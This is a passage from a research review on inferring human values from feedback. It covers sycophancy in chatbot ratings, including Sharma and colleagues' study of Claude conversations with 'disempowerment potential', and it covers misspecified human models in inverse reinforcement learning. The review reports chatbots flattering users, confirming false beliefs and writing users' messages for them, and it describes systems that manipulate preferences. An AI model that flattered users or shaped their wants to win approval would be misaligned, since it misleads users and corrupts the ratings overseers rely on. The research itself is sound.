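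A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favor replies that take the user's side. This would be hard to correct by telling people they are talking to a machine. In one experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The experiments also measured people's intentions right after the advice, not what they later did. In the live conversations, nobody independently judged the conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

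Participants often called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest. In the economic models of app use, by contrast, people know that they would be better off resisting temptation. Someone who thinks the advice they received was fair sees no reason to resist it and may never regret following it, so a later rating could be as favourable as the first.

### Ratings and regret in real conversations

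In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They called this disempowerment potential. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy, declare a partner "toxic", or write a complete message for the user to send in a romantic dispute.

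The researchers used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them. They then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers also looked for signs in the text that the harm had actually occurred:

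| Sign in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had adopted a moral judgment that was not their own | Well below average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

The last two groups often included users who expressed regret, such as people who sent a message Claude wrote and then felt it did not sound like them. The researchers identified these conversations partly by that regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. The first group is more troubling because most of these users still held the false belief, and their satisfaction was no sign of the error. Waiting longer before asking for a rating would help people who discover a mistake, but not people who continue to believe it.

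The ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and each applied to a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same person would have rated a different answer, so they cannot show that the harmful features caused the higher ratings. People may have liked the warmth or detail of these conversations despite their other effects.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, they generated up to 32 answers and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. The reward model therefore did not show the preference for disempowering answers that the raw user ratings suggested, but it did not reliably select against them either. The program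 that classified the answers was inconsistent, which may have hidden or exaggerated differences.

### Where immediate ratings hold up

Many requests are easier to judge than a quarrel or a conspiracy theory. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and it works, an immediate thumbs-up is good evidence that the answer helped. The corrected reading experiment supports this view, since the model became much more accurate once both it and the reward model had access to the passage. Sharma and colleagues' results also suggest that the risk depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. Software conversations made up around 40% of use. However, these figures cover only one kind of harm and don't measure how often ratings are wrong.

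Studies that ask people twice give a more direct test. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), users rated their own conversations with chatbots immediately and again later. Of 182 conversations, 71 had both ratings. Only ratings of trust changed significantly, mostly downwards, and the evidence was weak (p = 0.045, with several qualities tested). Some participants changed their minds soon after running a chatbot's code or trying its ideas. One participant found a response useful at first, but then followed it and found it unclear and impractical. The sample is too small to rule out modest changes in the other ratings, and people who gave a second rating may differ from those who did not.

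Even in personal matters, people can like advice that is good for them, and their ratings can later fall without the first ones having been wrong. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) asked people how likely they were to recommend the help they had received. At first, people who had used a chatbot gave ratings 0.86 standard deviations higher than a control group. Two weeks later the gap had shrunk to 0.32, but the chatbot had helped people make progress towards their goals. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people gave a chatbot session an average recommendation score of 7.9 out of 10 on the day, compared with 5.8 for a control activity, and the session's benefits were still present a week later.

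Evaluators can misjudge an answer even when they are able to check it. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators could run the programs, but they accepted 30% of the incorrect ones even before the model had trained on any approval signal. In the pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the benchmark used about 34.

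## How far a wrong human model can move the inferred values

Researchers had a benchmark to check against, so they could count the incorrect programs that evaluators accepted. A learner outside an experiment has only people's behaviour, which it interprets with a human model that is bound to be wrong somewhere. Several mathematical results address whether observing more behaviour could expose the mistake and, if not, how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one. These results range from alarming to reassuring, largely because they measure error in different ways.

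### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases, so it is the part a human model is meant to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner the best possible chance by assuming it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

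Suppose a person always steers the robot round the rug. Each row of the table predicts this behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward for going round | Reward for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: goes round whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximized the inferred reward would go round the rug if it assumed a rational planner and drive across it if it assumed an anti-rational one. If it assumed an indifferent planner, it would have no reason to do either.

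Any behaviour, however complicated, is optimal under a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. If the person's actions are instead assumed not to depend on their reward function, every reward function fits the behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule any of them out. Whatever the robot does, its loss under at least one of these reward functions is at least half the worst possible loss.

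The noisy-rational formula has the same symmetry. Because it depends only on β times the reward, a reward gap of 1 with β = 1 and a reward gap of −1 with β = −1 both predict that the person picks the first of two options 73% of the time. Designers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible but can't be confirmed from the person's choices.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

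When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. They argue that this favours the wrong explanations:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also contain a full description of it, because running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
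2. The explanations in the table need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions, such as "take the action with the highest reward". They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A realistic explanation needs more information, because it has to specify where the person makes mistakes and how large they are.

Anchoring is a bias in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Explaining an offer for chocolate realistically requires separating what the person thought the chocolate was worth from what the number added, but the offers do not determine how to separate the two.

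The claim about realistic explanations is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined "realistic". But the problem does not depend on it. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function provably adds almost nothing to the length of the program, as long as the programming language can express such reversals briefly. Comparing explanations by simplicity therefore cannot distinguish even the correct one from its exact opposite.

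### What people assume about one another

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. In response to their own result, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and a designer could build them into a learner.

In one example, Alice is playing poker and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

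An observer could learn more by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but only if they assume that people who know the cards usually choose actions that get them what they want. Examining how Alice makes decisions might also help. If she were a computer program, the observer might be able to tell from her code whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would still have to know what each variable stood for.

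Shared assumptions work well for ruling out the strangest explanations, since nobody believes that a person who avoids a rug is trying and failing to dirty it. The learner that explained Alice's detour to the doughnut shop also relied on such assumptions, because its designers had given it a short list of plausible biases. Shared assumptions are less useful when people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which people gave different answers to a puzzle about risk and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Observers might also disagree about whether someone who watches gossip videos every night enjoys them or is giving in to temptation.

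### A tiny error with a large effect

A designer who has ruled out the strange planners may still have a human model that is slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much such an error affects the inferred rewards. It measures the error by the model's divergence from the person's behaviour, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and the probability the model gives it, averaged over the actions the person takes. A perfect model has a divergence of 0. If a person goes round the rug 80% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the divergence is about 0.013.

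The first proven result is negative and applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to push a lever. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any divergence above 0, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the model but whose inferred rewards have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

One of their examples works like a slider that runs from 0 to 1. Some people want low settings and others want high ones. The learner sees one choice, at exactly 1. It infers that the person wants high settings, but the person wants low settings and is also strongly drawn to a small interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth of the slider's length and the attraction multiplies its probability by a billion, the person lands there less than once in a thousand choices. The learner's model of the person omits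 this attraction, so it is almost perfect on average but wrong about the one choice the learner saw.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and the construction supports their view. It defines a hypothetical person's bias from the demonstrations, so that the bias affects exactly the demonstrated actions and not nearly identical ones. Real biases, such as underestimating gravity, affect similar actions in similar ways.

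### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues then prove a positive result under an assumption called strong log-concavity. If the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against one of the numbers in the reward function, the curve must bend downward everywhere by at least some amount c. So once raising the number starts to make the action less likely, raising it further can never make the action more likely. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them switch to vanilla.

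Under this assumption, the following limit holds:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

The averages cover the demonstrations the learner might see and the situations the person encounters. If a better human model halves the divergence, the limit on the squared error also halves. If behaviour depends only weakly on the rewards, c is small and the limit is loose.

The assumption can fail even when the person behaves almost optimally. Hong and colleagues describe a small gridworld in which going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, where θ is the unknown number in the reward function. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Raising θ therefore makes a nearly optimal person less likely to go up and then more likely again, which violates the assumption. They warn that someone who relies on the limit when the assumption is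 false could get a disastrously wrong reward function without knowing it.

For myopia, they also derive a limit on the divergence itself:

divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × maximum reward × difference between the discount factors ÷ ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

Suppose there are four actions and the maximum reward is 1. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the person's is 0.5. The limit is 2 × 4 × 1 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 64, so the squared error in the rewards is at most 128 ÷ c.

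A divergence of 64 is impossible here. Rewards between −1 and 1 with a discount factor of 0.9 add up to between −10 and 10, so the values of two actions can differ by at most 20. The model therefore gives every action enough probability that the divergence cannot exceed about 21. The formula shows how the limit grows but is not useful for estimating the size of the error.

| Assumed discount factor | True discount factor | Limit on the divergence |
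|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 7.3 |

An error of 0.01 in the discount factor gives a limit 22 times as high when the factor is near 0.9 as when it is near 0.5. Distant rewards matter more to patient people, who have higher discount factors, so a small mistake about their patience can have a larger effect on their predicted behaviour.

### Ten people landing a spacecraft

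Hong and colleagues tested whether the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the human model when people's biases are not chosen to do the most damage. In gridworlds, simulated people either discounted future rewards too steeply or underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction. In Lunar Lander, some simulated players misjudged the effect of the thrusters and others were still learning to play. In all these cases, the reward error was smaller when the assumed human model was closer to the simulated person's behavior.

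They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them as a group. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the imitation program's behaviour, using a human model that mixed a nearly optimal player with the imitation program itself. As the imitation program's share increased, the error in the inferred position fell. The researchers saw no case where a small modelling error caused a very large reward error.

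This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had to infer only one number, and the imitation program blended ten people into a single consistent player. The researchers also had the right answer in advance and moved the human model directly towards it. A designer who adds one bias at a time could make the model better in some situations and worse in others.

### Why other simulations found large losses

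Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found that a learner with the wrong human model could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' results, because their limit on the reward error grows in proportion to the model's error and so allows a large reward error when the model is far off. Chan and colleagues often tested such cases by pairing a noisy-rational model with a strongly biased person. They also found that even a roughly correct model helped, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' claim that improving the model is worthwhile.

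The two studies also score the learner differently. If the true reward is 3 and the learner is 99.9% sure it is 2, the squared error of its best guess is 1, which is modest when the reward could be anything from 1 to 4. The log loss that Chan and colleagues used is at least 6.9, much worse than the 4.16 their learner would score with no data, because log loss severely penalizes confident mistakes. With longer demonstrations, the learner may become more certain of 2 without changing its best guess, which raises the log loss but not the squared error.

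Hong and colleagues also assume that, when the human model is right, exactly one reward function fits the demonstrations best. But Chan and colleagues' learner had to divide probability among candidate reward functions that could predict the same behaviour.

The better measure depends on how the system uses its guess about the person's values. If a robot acts on its best guess, the distance between that guess and the truth is a natural measure. If it asks for help when it is unsure, misplaced confidence is more dangerous, because the robot will not ask.

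### Which mistakes a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how the standard human models can be wrong and still let a learner with unlimited data infer an acceptable reward function, under two criteria. The weaker criterion requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

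| Human model | Mistakes that leave the best policies unchanged | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational | Any, if the person takes the best action most often in every situation | A wrong β only |
| Perfectly rational | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |

The noisy-rational model is therefore much safer than assuming perfect rationality. The person who myopically sent the robot across the rug in 12 of 20 trials fails the condition in the table, but someone who did so in only 8 would meet it. The learner would then correctly identify the best action, though it might misjudge how much better that action was.

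A wrong β is harmless here because, with unlimited data from one person, it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one, with two unrelated reward functions about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. In 2022, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly the right ranking.

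They explain this with a choice between a direct route and a detour. The numbers below are added for illustration. The direct route has a reward of 1. The detour has a reward of 180 at the first step and −200 at the second. At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0, so the person takes the direct route. At 0.89, it would be worth 180 − 0.89 × 200 = 2, and the detour would be better. A learner that assumes 0.89 and sees the person take the direct route will reject the true reward function. If the detour's rewards were ten times as large, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor would be enough.

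The example depends on large rewards that almost cancel out, as they do in an ordinary loan where the borrower gets 180 now and repays 200 later. Many tasks do not have this structure, and in those a small error in the discount factor will do little harm.

A false belief about the effects of actions can cause a similar reversal. Suppose a person thinks a floor is slippery, so that a step to the right goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for any of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for going straight and gives 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point per step on the slippery floor, so the person would act the same way under either. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first function rewards a step to the right and the second penalizes it.

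Skalse and Abate also criticize the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used. If option A's reward is 0.01 higher than option B's in one reward function and 0.01 lower in a second, the squared distance between these two gaps is 0.0004, but the reward functions rank the options in opposite orders. At β = 1, the person would pick A 50.25% of the time under the first reward function and 49.75% under the second, so a tiny change in behaviour could reverse the inferred ranking. By contrast, multiplying every reward by ten creates a large squared distance without changing the ranking.

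However, a reversed ranking matters little if the person hardly cares which option they get. The squared distance reflects this, but Skalse and Abate designed their measure to ignore the overall size of the rewards. They show that the problem remains even when all reward functions have the same overall size, because large rewards can still cancel out and leave behaviour almost unchanged.

Their results describe the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions can invalidate a guarantee. A designer could restore some guarantees by considering only certain kinds of reward function. For instance, if only one step in a task can earn a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best. But the designer would have to be sure that the person's real reward function is of that kind. Someone building a robot would most need to know how often real preferences fall into the bad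 cases, which neither Skalse and Abate nor Hong and colleagues measured.

### Whether there is a fixed reward function to find

All these results assume that the person has a true reward function and that the learner's task is to get close to it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people often construct preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose, so different situations can produce different preferences. People may also have no settled way of trading some values against others.

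Someone choosing between a job near their family and a more interesting job abroad may prefer neither, and may stay just as undecided if one of the jobs offers a slightly higher salary. If the jobs had equal scores, the higher salary should make that job the preferred one. A reward function has to give each job a number, so it cannot represent this indecision. Under the noisy-rational formula, choosing each job equally often means they are equally good.

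The system can also influence the preferences it is trying to learn. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, satisfying those preferences is not enough. A system could satisfy people's preferences by changing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

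*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a person whose reward function can change and a system that can affect how it changes. It compares eight definitions of what it would mean to serve such a person. Each one either encourages influence that the person may not want or makes the system too cautious. Modeling these changes therefore does not settle which of the person's successive reward functions the system should follow.

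The best reply is that a learner only needs a reward function that stays stable for the task and for as long as the system acts on it, not one that covers a person's whole life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one goal against another. For example, someone who wants a cup carried upright today will probably want it carried upright tomorrow. The reply is much weaker for a feed that someone uses for years, or for a chatbot that advises them on whether to leave a partner.

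Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning general-purpose assistants with standards for what a good assistant should do, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Developers would then not need a single fixed reward function, but they would still need a human model to learn the standards from people's judgments.

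## The four kinds of feedback compared

Every human model makes assumptions about which options a person had, how far ahead they looked and what their errors were like. For each kind of feedback, the table lists these assumptions, the departure from them with the best evidence, and how that departure usually affects the inferred values.

| Channel | Assumed options | Assumed time horizon | Treatment of error | Best-documented departure | Effect on inferred values |
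|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The whole task, at the designer's discount factor | Random, at each step or over the whole path | Planning too few steps ahead, or with false beliefs about the task | Too low for delayed rewards if the person is short-sighted; false beliefs can push either way |
| Physical correction | Every displacement of the arm at that moment | This push, after which the robot behaves perfectly | Random, and unrelated from one push to the next | Using one push to prepare for another | Too low for whatever the first push temporarily sacrifices |
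| Click | The items on the screen | The current item | Random | Missing items lower down, and giving in to temptation | Too high for items at the top and for tempting ones |
| Pairwise rating | The two answers on offer | The text or clip shown | Random, with the same β for every rater | Judging by style or flattery before the outcome is known | Too high for answers that make a good first impression |

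The evidence that demonstrators are short-sighted comes mostly from simulations. The other departures have been observed in real people, though linked pushes have been observed in only nine people.

### The same departure with opposite effects

The standard model of demonstrations assumes that people plan to the end of the task. The standard models of the other three kinds of feedback assume that people consider only the current push, item or answer, so people who plan ahead violate them.

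In the earlier example, one option brings a reward of 1 now, and the other brings nothing until a reward of 5 three steps later. If an impatient demonstrator takes the 1, a learner that assumes more patience undervalues the later reward. If a patient person waits for the 5, a recommender that ignores the future infers that the second option is itself worth more than 1, and may keep offering it even when it no longer leads to the later reward.

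Trying to communicate can also either help or mislead the learner. In the coloured-tile game, people who were teaching exaggerated their preferences, which helped the learner even though it had no information that they were teaching. The music listener who gave a thumbs-up to a punk song they hated was also communicating, but the rating was the opposite of their opinion of the song.

False beliefs can affect one kind of feedback but not another. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that someone who misunderstands the controls will give poor demonstrations but can still compare two finished paths, because comparing them requires no prediction. A robot that detected the problem could ask for comparisons instead. The paths must be finished, because when a clip stops early, the rater has to guess what comes next,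 as people did when they judged the self-driving car.

### Fitting β separately for each channel

Steering a robot arm well is harder than saying which of two motions looks better, yet engineers often use the same β for both. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this matters for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person chooses when to halt the robot. Their simulated person crossed a grid of coloured tiles, and the learner had to infer the reward for each colour. All the reward functions had the same overall size, so values of β were comparable across them.

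One learner used β = 1, another used the true β, and a third used an estimate of β from 20 practice answers about known reward functions. Each then received five answers about an unknown reward function. The researchers measured regret on a scale from 0 (acting as well as someone who knows the true rewards) to 1 (doing no better than acting at random).

Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the better of two options is worth 1 more, and a person with β = 1 picks the worse one, as they do 27% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 shifts its odds towards the opposite preference by a factor of 2.7. One that assumes β = 5 shifts them by a factor of 148, so a common mistake misleads it much more. A learner that assumes too low a β is less certain than it should be, but its best guess often leads to the same behaviour. Underestimating β made the inferred values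 less accurate but hardly changed regret.

Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that if the person never errs, the true reward function is always among the best explanations, however low the assumed β. But they overlook the formula's denominator. If the chosen option is truly better than the alternative by 1, then at β = 1 the true reward function gives the person's choice a probability of 73%. A reward function that doubles the gap gives it 88%, so it explains the choice better than the true one does. The simulations are stronger support for the advice to guess low.

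Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. When simulated demonstrators were both myopic and too focused on the best moment, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model of the biases. Fitting β did not help with optimism, partly because the best-fitting β varied from one reward function to another, so practice answers did not reliably indicate which β to use. These learners had only five answers to interpret, and the example of the myopic person and the rug showed that a lower β only delays the wrong conclusion as choices accumulate.

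Seven people then did the task themselves. The researchers made demonstrating awkward on purpose. The game ran at six steps a second, and the player's marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most clearly when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The sample is tiny, and the researchers could estimate β only because they had told people which rewards to pursue.

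### Which question to ask

β affects which question is most informative as well as how to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative when people were accurate, and comparisons when people were error-prone, even if β was the same for both.

Suppose a person's favourite of four colours is worth 1 to them and everything else is worth 0. In a demonstration, they can go to any of the four coloured tiles or to 20 grey ones. In a comparison, they choose between two coloured tiles. The table shows how many bits of information one answer gives on average, where 2 bits would identify the favourite for certain.

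| β | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In a demonstration, an accurate person goes straight to their favourite tile, but an error-prone person usually ends up on a grey one, from which the learner learns nothing. A comparison avoids this by leaving out the grey tiles.

A learner with the wrong β can therefore ask the wrong questions. Knowing the true β values mattered most for choosing questions when simulated people were very accurate at comparisons (β = 10) and very poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). It mattered more for interpreting the answers when the learner overestimated β for every kind of feedback and demonstrations were in fact the most reliable.

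Jeon and colleagues had earlier found that demonstrations help most at the start and comparisons later. Their learner could ask for either and tried to rule out as many reward functions as possible with each question. A demonstration indicates that the person prefers one path to every alternative, so it rules out many reward functions when the learner knows little. Later, the learner can ask for a comparison between two paths that the remaining reward functions rank differently. Jeon and colleagues also returned to the robot arm whose hand-set weights had passed two tests but left its behaviour elsewhere uncertain. One improved path and one comparison were enough to remove the bad motions in all four set-ups.

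Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. With five answers for each kind of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most. With unlimited answers, comparisons narrowed it down most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A demonstration identifies the best path from a starting point, but comparisons can also show whether the second-best path is better than the third and rank paths that start in different places.

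Both studies assumed that people never make mistakes, so their order is not a general rule. Ghosal and colleagues' results favour using comparisons from the start when the demonstrator is error-prone. The quality of the questions matters too. In mazes with lava, Larian and colleagues found that a learner learned more from randomly chosen stops than from randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to happen just before the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

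The ranking changes with the task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten tasks, including walking robots and motorway driving. Even when the feedback was error-free, no kind was best in every task. Scores for typical situations generally worked best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. The researchers call for studies with people to measure how much error and bias each kind contains in practice.

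### When the learner imagines the wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A recommender makes the same mistake when it counts unseen items as rejected.

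The researchers simulated people who demonstrated the best path they could think of across a grid with patches of lava. The robot assumed that these people had chosen from a different set of paths. Regret here is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Robot's assumed set compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best path in either set? | Average regret |
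|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Each has paths the other lacks | Yes | 0.00 |
| Larger | No | 0.23 |
| Each has paths the other lacks | No | 2.06 |

The mistakes did almost no harm when the best path was available to the person. The first two rows cancel exactly. If the person would choose the same path from either set, swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average over both is zero, as Freedman and colleagues prove.

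The severe cases are in the last row. In one, the person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set included that path but not the worse one, and every other path in it was shorter and touched less lava. The robot therefore inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys. Such reversals were rare, and the median regret was 0 in every row, but the highest regret among the 24 cases in the last row was 24.7.

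Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, since a larger set sometimes helped and is less likely to leave out the person's real alternatives. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) recommends assuming a small one. It proves that underestimating what people can do has a better worst case than overestimating it, because the robot then does not infer that people rejected a behavior they were unable to show.

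Whether to assume a large or small set of options depends on how often the person can choose the best one. On the averages in the table, assuming too large a set works better than assuming too small a set only if the best path is available to the person at least 70% of the time. That threshold is rough because each average covers only 24 simulated cases, but it suggests assuming a small set for someone struggling with a difficult joystick and a large one for someone moving a light arm by hand.

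Clicks are harder to interpret because the platform chooses which options people see. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) shows that estimates of preferences can be biased when those options depend on what people like. Suppose 10% of users love horror films, the recommender shows horror only to them, and they click on 60% of the horror films they see. A learner that pools all users' clicks would compute a 60% click rate for horror and may predict that it would be popular with everyone.

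Methods that learn from corrections can assume too few kinds of correction. Ngui and colleagues note that earlier methods allow the person only to move the robot, but moving an object in the scene could reveal something different.

### The choice of channel as evidence

When a person can either switch a robot off or push it onto a better path, choosing the switch reveals something about their preferences. Milli calls this choice between kinds of feedback a meta-choice. Jeon and colleagues, including Milli, model it with the noisy-rational formula. The options are the kinds of feedback, and the reward of each is the average reward of the paths the person would produce by using it. A separate rationality parameter, β₀, sets how reliably people pick the kind with the higher reward.

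Suppose every push that would get the robot to its goal takes it through lava. If lava is harmless, pushing is worth 1 and switching off is worth 0. If lava is harmful, pushing is worth −1 and switching off is still worth 0. The person switches the robot off. With equal initial beliefs, the choice of channel alone raises the robot's probability that lava is harmful to 73% if β₀ = 1 and to 95% if β₀ = 3. In simulations, a robot that used this evidence learned more than one that ignored it. It also learned from the opposite choice, because someone who pushes the robot when they could have switched it off probably cares about reaching the goal.

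But the person may have pressed the switch because it was closer, or because they did not know the robot could learn from a push. To measure the effect of such a misreading, the researchers varied both the simulated person's β₀ and the one the robot assumed. If the person chose channels at random and the robot assumed they chose carefully, its beliefs were far off and its regret was high. If the person chose with at least moderate care, getting β₀ wrong made little difference. The researchers conclude that a robot should ignore the choice of channel when people seem to choose badly.

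Some systems, such as Mehta and Losey's, let people choose whether to teach through demonstrations, corrections or preferences. People may choose the least tiring method instead of the most informative one. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the model of people's choices could include effort, but they did not test this.

### When channels disagree

If a person's demonstrations and ratings imply different reward functions, at least one model of how the person gives feedback is probably wrong. The usual way of combining kinds of feedback can hide the disagreement, because it multiplies their probabilities and fits a single reward function to all the data.

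Suppose the person making that choice between 1 now and 5 later has a discount factor of 0.5. With β = 1, they take the early reward in 59% of demonstrations. Asked to compare the two finished outcomes, they might ignore the delay and prefer the 5 in 98% of cases. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers a later reward of 0.86 from the demonstrations and 5 from the comparisons. Given equal amounts of both, it estimates about 2.3, which fits neither kind of feedback. It then predicts that the person will take the early reward in 33% of demonstrations and prefer the later one in 79% of comparisons. Both errors are large enough for a designer to notice, but only by checking the demonstrations and comparisons separately.

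In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) infer one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, with a separate human model for each. The model for stops, for instance, assumes that a person becomes more likely to stop the robot as its mistakes add up. The researchers report that the learner's uncertainty about the rewards helps to analyse whether the four kinds of feedback are consistent.

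When two channels conflict, we can't tell from the conflict alone which one to believe. In the example, the comparisons are right, but the demonstrations might have been better evidence if people had judged unfinished clips of an agent they wrongly thought was clumsy. In work on Twitter, Milli assumed that users' explicit requests to see less of something were reliable and used them to interpret the users' other behaviour, so the result is only as reliable as those requests.

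Two channels can also agree because the same bias affects both. If the person discounts just as steeply when comparing outcomes, the learner infers a later reward of 0.86 from the demonstrations and about 0.63 from the comparisons, and both estimates wrongly put the later reward below the early one. This is a particular risk when the channels are similar. For example, someone who likes a flattering answer may give it a thumbs-up and also prefer it in a pairwise comparison. A useful check needs a channel that the suspected bias does not affect, such as a rating made after the outcome is known.

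No study seems to compare these errors across robots, recommender systems and chatbots. The experiments that combine channels use gridworlds, simulated vehicles and robot arms, mostly with simulated people. Studies of feeds and chatbots use measures such as satisfaction, willingness to pay or regret after a purchase, which cannot be converted into a robot's lost reward. A direct comparison would observe the same people using all three kinds of system, independently record what they wanted, and measure the errors on one scale. For now, the evidence is much stronger on the direction of each channel's typical error than on which channel misleads a learner most.

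## Repairing the human model

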